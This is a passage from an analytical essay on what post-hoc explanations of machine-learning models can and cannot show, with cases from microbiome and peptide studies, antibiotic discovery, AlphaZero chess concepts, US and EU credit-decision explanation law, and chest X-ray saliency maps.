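For a 5 by 3 field, this correctly gives (64 − 4)/4 = 15, and it works for every other field too. A faithful account of the calculation would mention the difference between the length and the width, which plays no part in how crops grow. Another model might multiply the two sides. A scientist with that model would reach a truer conclusion, but only by luck, because the accuracy and fidelity scores would be the same for both models.

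This seems right about mechanisms but too strong about the other things Oh and Jin count as structure. SHAP values and counterfactuals depend only on a model's outputs, so they would be identical for the two models. If the model is also right about deliberately lengthened fields, then "another metre of length would add this much yield" is true of the crop as well as the model, however the model calculates yield. But researchers can confirm this only by deliberately lengthening some fields, not from observational data alone.

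Researchers could also build causal knowledge into the model, so that it combines features only in ways that match known causes. A faithful explanation might then describe the world correctly. Oh and Jin agree but reply that the structure came from the researchers' assumptions, so the researchers did not discover it by explaining the model. The model can still work differently from the world at any level of detail that the assumptions don't cover.

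### Explanations as sources of hypotheses

Oh and Jin reject only the strong claim that an explanation of an accurate model shows how a phenomenon actually works. They accept that it can show how the phenomenon might work, if existing theory or further evidence makes the idea worth taking seriously. Oh (2024) had already defended much the same view in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*.

Critics such as Cynthia Rudin object that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model. Oh answers that scientists routinely learn from approximations, and that even a readable model only approximates the world. On this view, an imperfect explanation is useful if researchers state its limits and test the hypotheses it suggests. But the comparison with ordinary science is weaker than it looks, because a physicist who ignores friction knows what is missing and roughly how much it matters, whereas someone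 who uses LIME on a large network often doesn't know where the explanation is wrong. Oh wants researchers to keep in mind where an explanation departs from the model, but acknowledges that the paper offers no measurable standard for doing so.

Oh's main example is a study by Klein and colleagues of pancreas tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. Their best model relied on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve tissue rather than on the insulin-producing beta cells, the usual focus of diabetes research. The explanations also led the team to look at fat cells. After adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, they found that fat cells were closer to the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells, in people with diabetes.

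Once the team had measured the distances, the finding no longer depended on the model or the fidelity of its explanations. An unfaithful heatmap could have prompted the same measurement. The finding is an association, so another experiment would be needed to test whether the fat cells harm the islets. Oh acknowledges that the argument relies mainly on this one case.

The two papers therefore agree on most of what a researcher should do, which is unsurprising since Oh wrote one and co-wrote the other. Both treat an explanation as a source of hypotheses that need evidence from outside the model. They differ mainly over how much credit the explanation deserves. The earlier paper calls post-hoc methods legitimate tools for producing scientific knowledge, while the later one attributes the justification to the outside evidence. Neither paper shows how often the hypotheses turn out to be true compared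 with those from a source that takes less work, such as a table of correlations. That comparison matters more in practice, because explanations would add little if their hypotheses were true no more often than the table's.

### Separate models in four groups of patients

One way to test a finding is to train a new model on different people and see whether its explanation matches. *Cross-cohort generalization limitations in gut microbiome-based Alzheimer's disease classifiers* (Chakravarthy, 2026) did this with public data on gut bacteria from 214 people with Alzheimer's disease and 187 without, taken from three studies in China and one in Kazakhstan. For each study, Chakravarthy trained a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model (LightGBM), then used SHAP to rank the genera (groups of related species) by importance to each model.

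The scores in the table are for logistic regression. Each score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Study | People | Score when trained on the same study | Score when trained on the other three | Top genus, logistic regression | Top genus, LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | 86 | 0.665 | 0.506 | *Subdoligranulum* | *Lachnoclostridium* |
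| China, 2019 | 60 | 0.996 | 0.812 | *Akkermansia* | *Bacteroides* |
| China, 2020 | 171 | 0.890 | 0.679 | *Akkermansia* | *Akkermansia* |
| Kazakhstan, 2022 | 84 | 0.737 | 0.609 | *Akkermansia* | *Castellaniella* |

The lists of important bacteria overlapped only a little. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the average overlap between two studies' top 20 genera was 0.135 for logistic regression (about five shared genera) and 0.058 for LightGBM (about two). Two random lists drawn from all 396 genera would share about one. A fairer comparison leaves out the many genera that are rare in some of the studies, and random lists drawn from the rest would share about two. Only logistic regression clearly exceeded that level.

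Chakravarthy also checked whether each genus raised or lowered the predicted risk in the logistic regressions. Each study had ten training runs on overlapping sets of people, and a direction counted as stable if at least eight runs agreed. Eight genera had a stable positive weight in one study and a stable negative weight in another. For example, more *Romboutsia* predicted a lower risk in all three Chinese studies and a higher risk in Kazakhstan. *Akkermansia* had a positive weight in every run of every study, which makes it the most promising candidate. Even so, if the directions were random, one genus in eight would have the same direction in all four studies.

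Average SHAP values would not have shown this agreement, because the average for *Akkermansia* was negative in two studies and positive in the other two. As in the GPT-2 experiment, the sign of an average SHAP value depends on the background data as well as on the feature's weight, so it can change even when the model treats the genus in the same way. For example, with a weight of 2 and a background average of 5.0, the average SHAP value is +0.2 if the people whose predictions are being explained average 5.1, and −0.2 if they average 4.9. Judging direction by average SHAP values would have produced 12 apparent reversals instead of eight.

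The low overlap has several possible causes. Retraining can reorder correlated features even on the same people, and small samples make this worse. People in the four studies may also differ in diet or in the biology of their disease. Comparing models trained on two halves of one study would help show how much of the disagreement comes from sample size alone.

Laboratory procedures are another possible cause. The Kazakh study used a different sequencing method from the others. In the 2019 Chinese study, the recorded DNA read length was 600 for every patient and 602 for every healthy person. Chakravarthy cut the reads to a common length, so the difference couldn't affect the results directly, but it suggests the laboratory may have processed the two groups separately. That could account for the nearly perfect score of 0.996. Two standard programs for removing differences between studies changed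 the average score on a new study by at most 0.007.

These results show that a ranking from one of these studies poorly predicts the ranking from another, not that gut bacteria are irrelevant to Alzheimer's disease. The agreement on *Akkermansia* is better evidence than any single ranking, but the disease could alter people's gut bacteria by changing what they eat, or the genus could be a suppressor variable.

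### One model on two datasets

*ToxiFusion* (Ayyoubi, Khosravi and Khosravi, 2026) reports far better agreement. They trained a boosted-tree model on 4,129 peptides (short chains of amino acids) to predict which are toxic. Its 676 features were the share of each amino acid, the share of each pair of neighbouring amino acids, and 256 numbers derived from a language model trained on proteins. They used the same model to calculate SHAP values for 200 test peptides and for 334 peptides from another collection. The two feature rankings had a correlation of 0.999 and shared 19 of their top 20 features.

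The two studies measured different things, so sharing 19 of 20 is not necessarily better than sharing five of 20. Chakravarthy trained a new model on each group of people, so each model could have found different bacteria. Ayyoubi and colleagues used one model without retraining it, and SHAP calculates its values from the model and the inputs without using the correct answers. If someone had swapped the "toxic" and "nontoxic" labels on all 334 peptides, the model would have been wrong about 92% of them, but the SHAP ranking would have been the same.

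Because the model is frozen, the feature ranking can change only if the inputs do. The correlation of 0.999 therefore shows that the model relies on much the same features for both collections, which is useful to anyone who wants to apply it to similar peptides. Ayyoubi and colleagues state that this correlation is not independent replication, and that a separately trained model might rank the features differently.

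The accuracy on the second collection is better evidence about toxicity, because it is calculated from the labels. The correlation between the predictions and the true labels was 0.835. But the two collections were not very independent. The second originally contained 580 peptides, and the researchers removed 246 that also appeared in the training data.

In both collections, the most important feature was the share of the amino acid cysteine. A rule that used only the presence of cysteine had a correlation of 0.545 with the labels of the 200 test peptides, compared with 0.718 for the full model. The model tended to miss toxic peptides with little cysteine and to flag harmless ones with more. Cysteine might help make peptides toxic, or toxic peptides with a lot of cysteine might be common in the collections. Chemists could find out which by replacing the cysteine in some peptides and measuring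 whether they become less toxic.

Applying an unchanged model to new patients can also appear to confirm a medical finding. In *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, Chunta, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 8,823 heart patients in Calgary and applied it unchanged to 10,596 in Edmonton. They used SHAP on the Edmonton patients to assess whether the model's reasoning had transferred. But because the model was the same, any differences in the SHAP results could come only from differences between the patients. The accuracy test was more informative, showing that the chance of ranking patients correctly fell only from 0.698 to 0.687.

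Even that result concerns medical practice more than disease. The model predicted which patients would have an invasive examination of their arteries within 90 days of a scan, which depends partly on doctors' decisions. In Ottawa, only 3.0% of patients had the examination, compared with 13.2% in Calgary. Age and the use of nitrates, a treatment for chest pain, were among the strongest predictors, but they may show whom doctors in Alberta refer rather than what blocks an artery.

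### Laboratory tests: antibiotics

Swapping the markers on an X-ray tests an explanation's fidelity, because it changes the model's input. Testing whether what the explanation says holds beyond the model requires changing something in the world. Wong and colleagues did this in a search for antibiotics, which the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* presents as a significant advance. They measured how 39,312 compounds affected the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and human cells. They then trained graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, and used them to score about 12 million other compounds.

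For the promising compounds, a search program looked for a small part of the molecule that the model still scored as active by itself. Each part, called a rationale, gives chemists the hypothesis that other molecules containing it should also kill the bacteria. The team tested 283 compounds in the laboratory, and active ones were especially common in the groups defined by rationales. One group worked against MRSA, a form of *S. aureus* that resists many antibiotics, and against resistant enterococci. A compound from that group reduced MRSA in two kinds of infection in mice.

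The mouse experiments are good evidence that the model's prediction was right, but weaker evidence for the explanation. Stokes and colleagues had already used a neural network to find another antibiotic, halicin, without explaining the network's prediction. The pattern among the 283 compounds is more relevant to the explanation. A stricter test would compare compounds with equally high predicted activity, some with a rationale and some without. Chemists could also alter the part of the molecule identified in the rationale, and alter a different part in a control compound.

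The laboratory work also indicated that the drugs work by disrupting the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane. A rationale identifies part of a molecule and contains no information about membranes. The explanation helped to identify a class of drugs, but the mechanism came from other experiments, as one would expect from Oh and Jin's argument.

### Teaching tests: chess

The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could still recover many human chess concepts from its internal values. A model can therefore develop representations that match human ideas without training on human play, although accuracy alone doesn't guarantee this.

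In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have. They searched AlphaZero's internal values for patterns that could represent a concept, and kept those that seemed new and teachable. They chose positions that illustrated each concept and used them to teach four grandmasters. According to the Lichess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, these were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The grandmasters tried to solve some positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions, on which all four did better.

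This is a harder test than asking people whether an explanation seems helpful, because the grandmasters had to use what they had learned. But four people is a very small sample, and practice with AlphaZero's unusual style might have helped them regardless of the concepts. A comparison group that studied randomly chosen AlphaZero positions would separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of practice.

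In chess, what people learn from a model is also unusually easy to apply beyond it. AlphaZero plays better than any person, so someone who learns to choose its moves will usually play better chess. The grandmasters don't need to know whether they think about a position the way the program does. A doctor who learned to imitate an accurate Alzheimer's model might similarly get better at diagnosis, but would not learn from this what causes the disease.

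### Designs that support reusing a finding

The studies differ mainly in what the researchers changed between the original finding and the test:

| What changes | What agreement supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The data, with a frozen model | The model relies on the same features for both datasets | The feature may matter only to this model |
| The model, retrained on the same data | The finding is not an accident of one training run | The dataset may contain a shortcut |
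| The model and the population | The finding is not peculiar to one dataset | Every population may share the same shortcut |
| The feature itself, in an experiment | The feature affects the outcome under the conditions tested | The mechanism may differ from the one proposed |

A general claim about a disease should at least require independent retraining in new populations. The data should come from laboratories with different procedures, since a shared procedure could produce the same false finding everywhere. A claim about causes also needs an experiment, or an unusual situation that separates the feature from everything that normally accompanies it.

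*Akkermansia* has passed the test of retraining in four populations, at least for logistic regression. Chakravarthy also cites experimental evidence that gut bacteria as a whole can matter. Mice bred to develop amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, had less of it when raised without any gut bacteria. That experiment can't identify the genus responsible. A better test of the models' finding would be to raise two groups of these mice with the same gut bacteria, except that one group lacks *Akkermansia*, and compare the amyloid in their brains.

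## Explanations in use: credit decisions and medical imaging

Loan applicants and radiologists may have to act on explanations that they can't check. A scientist who doubts an explanation can run another experiment, but an applicant who has just been turned down usually can't, and a radiologist with a long queue of chest X-rays seldom has time to.

### What a US lender has to disclose

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant an adverse action notice, which states the principal reasons or the applicant's right to ask for them. The duty comes from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B sets out the details. Shanklin and colleagues find from the law's history that the requirement was meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and to show applicants where they fell short so that they could improve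 their record or correct a mistake in it.

*Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on the regulation, says that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This amounts to a legal requirement of fidelity. A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored, and it can't leave out a principal one. It must give the real reason even when that reason looks odd, such as "age of automobile". The commentary doesn't require a specific number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help.

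The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Stating "length of residence" as a reason is enough, so a notice can be accurate and still contain very little information.

The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The two methods can rank the factors differently. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for credit history and 30 for income. If people who just passed average 35 and 40, the shortfalls are 15 and 10, and credit history comes first. If all applicants average 40 and 55, the shortfalls are 20 and 25, and income comes first. Both notices would be lawful and would accurately reflect the scorecard.

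Lenders still owe specific reasons, although the rules around this duty have changed recently. Shanklin and colleagues summarise CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) as holding that lenders owe these reasons even when an algorithm is too complex for them to identify any. The agency withdrew that circular in May 2025, together with CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), which dealt with similar issues. On April 22, 2026, it issued a final rule amending Regulation B. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the law no longer recognises claims based on disparate impact, where a neutral-looking policy harms one group more than another. The rule took effect on July 21, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress. Four organisations sued to overturn it in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive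 Relief* (2026).

Shanklin and colleagues point out that the rule did not change the notice requirements or the official commentary. It also kept the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, the kind of discrimination that the notices mainly deter.

In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. The title uses the current administration's term for AI. The framework covers credit decisions but sets no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework does not address the risk that models will reject creditworthy people without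 a clear reason. The group also wants independent audits of lending models, as NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports.

From January 1, 2027, Colorado will go further by requiring banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and to let them correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). That would help customers whose records are wrong, whichever reasons the notice names, but it wouldn't show which of the data mattered to the decision.

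### How one bank's procedure picks the reasons

Nair and colleagues, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed a procedure in 2022 for choosing the reasons when the model is complex, and the company later filed a patent application for it. Shanklin and colleagues analysed it in 2026. It works like this:

1. The model estimates the applicant's chance of default, and the lender refuses anyone above a cut-off. The procedure converts this chance p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so a higher number is worse for the applicant.
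2. The lender sorts related features into factors that it can describe to a customer. Several measures of past borrowing might become "credit history".
3. The lender chooses a reference, which is the profile of an applicant it would approve.
4. A program calculates each factor's SHAP value by switching the factors, in every possible order, from the reference's values to the applicant's.
5. The notice names the factors with the largest values, up to a fixed number.

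Researchers call these values baseline Shapley contributions, because they divide the gap between the applicant and a single baseline profile.

Choosing the largest contributions is the same as choosing the list with the highest mean contribution. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this also ranks lists of equal length exactly as a certain fidelity test would. Let N be the k factors named in the notice, and let D be a random group of factors that the tester resets to their reference values. The notice's score is

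$$\text{Corr}_{D}\left(s(x)-s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N\cap D|}{k}\right)$$

Here s(x) is the applicant's log-odds and s(x^{∖D}) is what remains after the reset. A notice does well if the log-odds fall most when the reset group includes many of the factors it names. The groups are not equally likely. With m factors in total, a group of size |D| has a probability proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\binom{m}{|D|}\,|D|\,(m-|D|)}$$

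With four factors, this makes any particular single factor twice as likely to be the reset group as any particular pair.

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which the procedure picks an unhelpful list. An applicant has a short credit history and uses a high share of their available credit. Together these raise the log-odds by 4, though neither has any effect alone. A missed payment adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

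| Factor | Baseline Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons lists the missed payment and the inquiries. This pair scores 0.69 on the correlation test, and the lowest score of any pair, 0.43, is for credit history and use of credit. But if the applicant is 3.5 above the cut-off, correcting the use of credit alone would get them the loan, while correcting either listed factor alone would not. If the lender had the wrong figure for use of credit, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

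Ranking factors by the last column doesn't always work. If the penalty of 4 applied when *either* fact was present, correcting only one would leave the penalty in place, and both factors would score zero despite causing a large part of the refusal.

### What the law settles and what it leaves open

The best-supported choice is a reference close to the approval line. A notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, so the natural comparison is with someone who was barely approved. The first method in the CFPB's commentary makes this comparison, which also suits the educational purpose because applicants need to know what would have been enough. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature. The resulting reasons could separate the applicant from very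 good customers and have little to do with the refusal.

The support is real but falls short of a requirement, since the commentary's second method compares the applicant with everyone.

How to divide joint effects remains open. Splitting them equally avoids counting the same 4 points twice, which makes sense if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility. The regulation doesn't define the term that way, and the notice doesn't have to include any amounts. The aim of helping applicants find errors and improve their records is a reason to list the factors whose correction would help most. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender has to show that the Shapley ranking serves that aim, but they don't propose another rule.

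The problem hardly arises with an old-fashioned scorecard, which gives points for each factor and adds them up. Switching a factor changes the total by the same amount whatever order the factors are switched in, so its baseline Shapley contribution is the applicant's shortfall on that factor. If the reference has the average points of people who just passed, the bank's procedure gives the same reasons as the commentary's first method. The commentary assumes that each factor has its own score. That isn't true of models with interactions, which are the models lenders want a new procedure for.

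The ranking also can't determine how many reasons to list, because it compares only lists of equal length. If one factor accounts for nearly the whole gap, a notice with four reasons will include three that barely mattered. If six factors matter equally, a four-reason notice will leave out two, although the commentary forbids omitting a principal reason.

### When income and debt move together

Retraining a model can change the stated reason for a credit decision even if the lender keeps the procedure the same. Caraker and colleagues give the example of annual income and the debt-to-income ratio, whose correlation in lending data they put at roughly 0.7 to 0.85. They call a report that cites income as the main factor a "coin flip", because over 20 retrained models SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half.

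This is an illustration, not a measurement, and the theorem is about a model's overall ranking of features, not one applicant's reasons. But the same thing could happen to an applicant. Let a be how far someone's income falls short of the reference and b how far their debt ratio exceeds it, both on a standard scale. Suppose one training run produces the risk score 3a + b and another produces a + 3b. Because a and b are usually similar, the two models mostly lead to the same refusals. An applicant with a = b = 1 scores 4 under both. The main reason for the first score is income, which contributes 3 of the 4 points, while the main reason for the second is the debt ratio, which also contributes 3.

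Each notice would accurately describe the model that made the decision, which is all the regulation requires. The notices would be less useful as advice. An applicant who spent a year raising their income because of the first notice might find that the lender had since retrained its model, which now gave three times as much weight to the debt ratio.

Retraining does less damage if the notice has room for four reasons, because both factors will probably appear and only their order will change. The lender could also combine them into one factor, "income in relation to debts", which would contribute 4 points under either model. This would be more stable but less specific. The conflict also arises only when two factors are nearly equal in importance, and the rankings in the Lending Club data were stable, so "coin flip" is too strong a description of credit notices in general.

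Income and the debt-to-income ratio also cause trouble within a single model, because the ratio is calculated from income. Suppose the applicant earns $30,000 and pays $15,000 a year towards debts, a ratio of 50%, and the reference income is $50,000. When the program switches only the income, the ratio stays at 50%, which implies debt payments of $25,000. Part of income's contribution therefore comes from a comparison with someone who earns more but also pays more towards debts, which is probably not what the applicant would understand by "insufficient income".

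### A handwritten phrase chosen by a computed score

The reason code on an adverse action notice is partly bespoke and partly generated. People write the list of phrases in advance, and a computed score selects from it. Either the wording or the selection can be wrong even when the other is right.

The score fails if it ranks the wrong factors highest, whether because of the reference, the way it treats interactions, or sampling error. The phrase will then be clear and familiar but irrelevant to the decision.

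The phrase used to state a reason can mislead an applicant even when the score is right. Appendix C of Regulation B, in the copy published by CustomsMobile, warns lenders against ticking the closest item on a standard form. A lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would mislead an applicant who has good references from finance companies. Reusing standard phrases from one lender to the next is easy but risky, because the factors in a new model may not match a list written for an old one.

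A phrase can also add a claim that the score doesn't support. Suppose a model penalises people with very few credit accounts and people with very many. The score shows only that the number of accounts counted against the applicant. If the code reads "too few accounts", it will be false for some of the people who receive it, and they may open new accounts and make things worse. The commentary allows "number of accounts", which would be true for everyone, but applicants would have to guess whether they have too few or too many.

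A lender can test the score by running the model on altered applications. The phrase needs a separate test of whether a person who believed it would draw a correct conclusion about the model, because a fidelity score for the attributions doesn't measure that.

### When the provider and the recipient disagree

A provider with an interest in harmless-looking reasons can influence which reasons an explanation contains.

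In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for meeting the law's transparency aims, and that other mechanisms can often achieve those aims better. Developers who explain a model to themselves want the truth about it, but the law usually demands explanations where the two sides have opposing interests, as when a refused applicant might complain or sue. Post-hoc explanations are ambiguous because reasonable methods and settings give different answers for the same decision, and there is often no agreed fact about which is correct. The provider chooses the method and settings, and the recipient sees only the result.

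The law punishes false reasons, which deters a lender from naming a factor the model never used. But it does little to control which of two accurate notices the lender sends, such as the one that lists credit history first or the one that lists income first. The applicant has only the notice to go on, unlike the fraud analysts, who gained nothing from explanations but could look at the purchase itself.

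The conclusion still seems too broad. An examiner with access to the model can rerun the procedure, and a regulator could remove much of the ambiguity by requiring every lender to use the same reference and treat joint effects the same way. The result would still depend partly on convention, but lenders could no longer choose that convention case by case. The argument is strongest where nobody outside the company can run the model.

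### The right to an explanation in the European Union

European law gives the applicant a broader right, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the dispute on February 27, 2025, as SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts. The court held that the company must explain the method it "actually applied" and make clear to the customer which personal details it used and how. Handing over the algorithm or describing every computational step isn't enough.

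The words "actually applied" make fidelity part of the right, as in the United States. But the European right also requires an explanation of how the data were used, so a bare factor such as "length of residence", which satisfies the American commentary, would probably not be enough. The court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient, which is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed for the GDPR in 2017. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. That partly answers Bordt and colleagues, because someone other than the provider can examine the information.

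The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which applies from November 20, 2026, also gives borrowers a right to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment and to a review by a person. The AI Act includes a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision. None of these laws specifies an explanation method or a fidelity test. SmarterArticles cites a Polish legal scholar who calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and a 2026 review that found that most research meant to connect the law with explanation methods fails to do so.

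### Heat maps and radiologists' markings

In medical imaging, the usual explanation is a heat map laid over the scan. A doctor who sees a bright patch over the left lung may take it as the location of the disease or as the part of the image that led the network to its answer. The map can be accurate under one interpretation and inaccurate under the other.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) tested eight heat-map methods in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, using networks that detected a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) or pneumonia on chest X-rays. They compared the maps with experts' markings of the disease and scored the match by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the map ranks every diseased pixel above every healthy one. They also ran the weight-scrambling check on each method.

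| Disease | Eight heat-map methods | Network trained to locate the disease | Methods that failed the weight check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.024 to 0.224 | 0.404 | 5 of 8 |
| Pneumonia | 0.160 to 0.519 | 0.596 | 2 of 8 |

The first two columns of scores are good evidence that doctors shouldn't use these maps to find disease, but much weaker evidence about fidelity. The networks being explained were trained only on whether an X-ray showed the disease, whereas the comparison networks were trained on markings of where it was. A classifier doesn't have to use the whole diseased area, and it may use something else entirely.

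Classifiers trained to detect a collapsed lung on X-rays often rely on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, because many of the X-rays labelled as positive show patients who already have one. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found that one network had a 94% chance of ranking a patient with a collapsed lung and a drain above a healthy patient, but only a 77% chance if there was no drain. A faithful heat map for such a network should highlight the drain, which would count as an error if the map were scored against radiologists' markings.

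There are four possible cases:

| | The network used the diseased area | The network used something else |
|---|---|---|
| **The map highlights the diseased area** | Right about the disease and the network | Looks right but hides a fault |
| **The map highlights something else** | Wrong about both | Faithful, and exposes a fault |

Radiologists' markings can show whether an explanation map highlights the regions that radiologists consider relevant, but not whether it reflects how the model made its prediction. The most dangerous case is a map that matches the markings but misrepresents the model, because doctors tend to approve of a map that matches their own judgement, as Han and colleagues found.

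The weight check bears on the columns, and five of the eight methods failed it, which is a poor result. For the three that passed on the same data, passing is weak evidence, because Arun and colleagues measured the change by structural similarity, on which pure noise also does well. They also found that most methods' maps were less consistent than those of networks trained to locate disease, both across retrained networks and across different types of network. That matters to a hospital that updates its software and expects the maps to look the same, but it does not necessarily make the maps unfaithful, since faithful maps of two different networks may differ.

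Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, made the comparison with people fairer by having a second group of radiologists mark the same images. Radiologists don't agree perfectly, so the second group's score is a realistic target. All seven heat-map methods did significantly worse than that group across ten conditions. GradCAM was generally the best of the seven. It fell furthest behind the radiologists on small or irregularly shaped abnormalities, which doctors are also most likely to need help finding, and it did better when the network was more confident.

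Both audits used networks that are now several years old. The methods may rank differently on newer ones, as Nishankar and colleagues found for ordinary photographs, but two separate tests are still necessary.

Arun and colleagues recommend locating disease with a network trained to do so. This is good advice, but the outline such a network draws doesn't explain why a different network flagged the image. A hospital that suspects its classifier relies on chest drains can compare the classifier's accuracy on patients with and without them, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did. This comparison doesn't require a heat map, but someone has to identify drains as a possible cause first.
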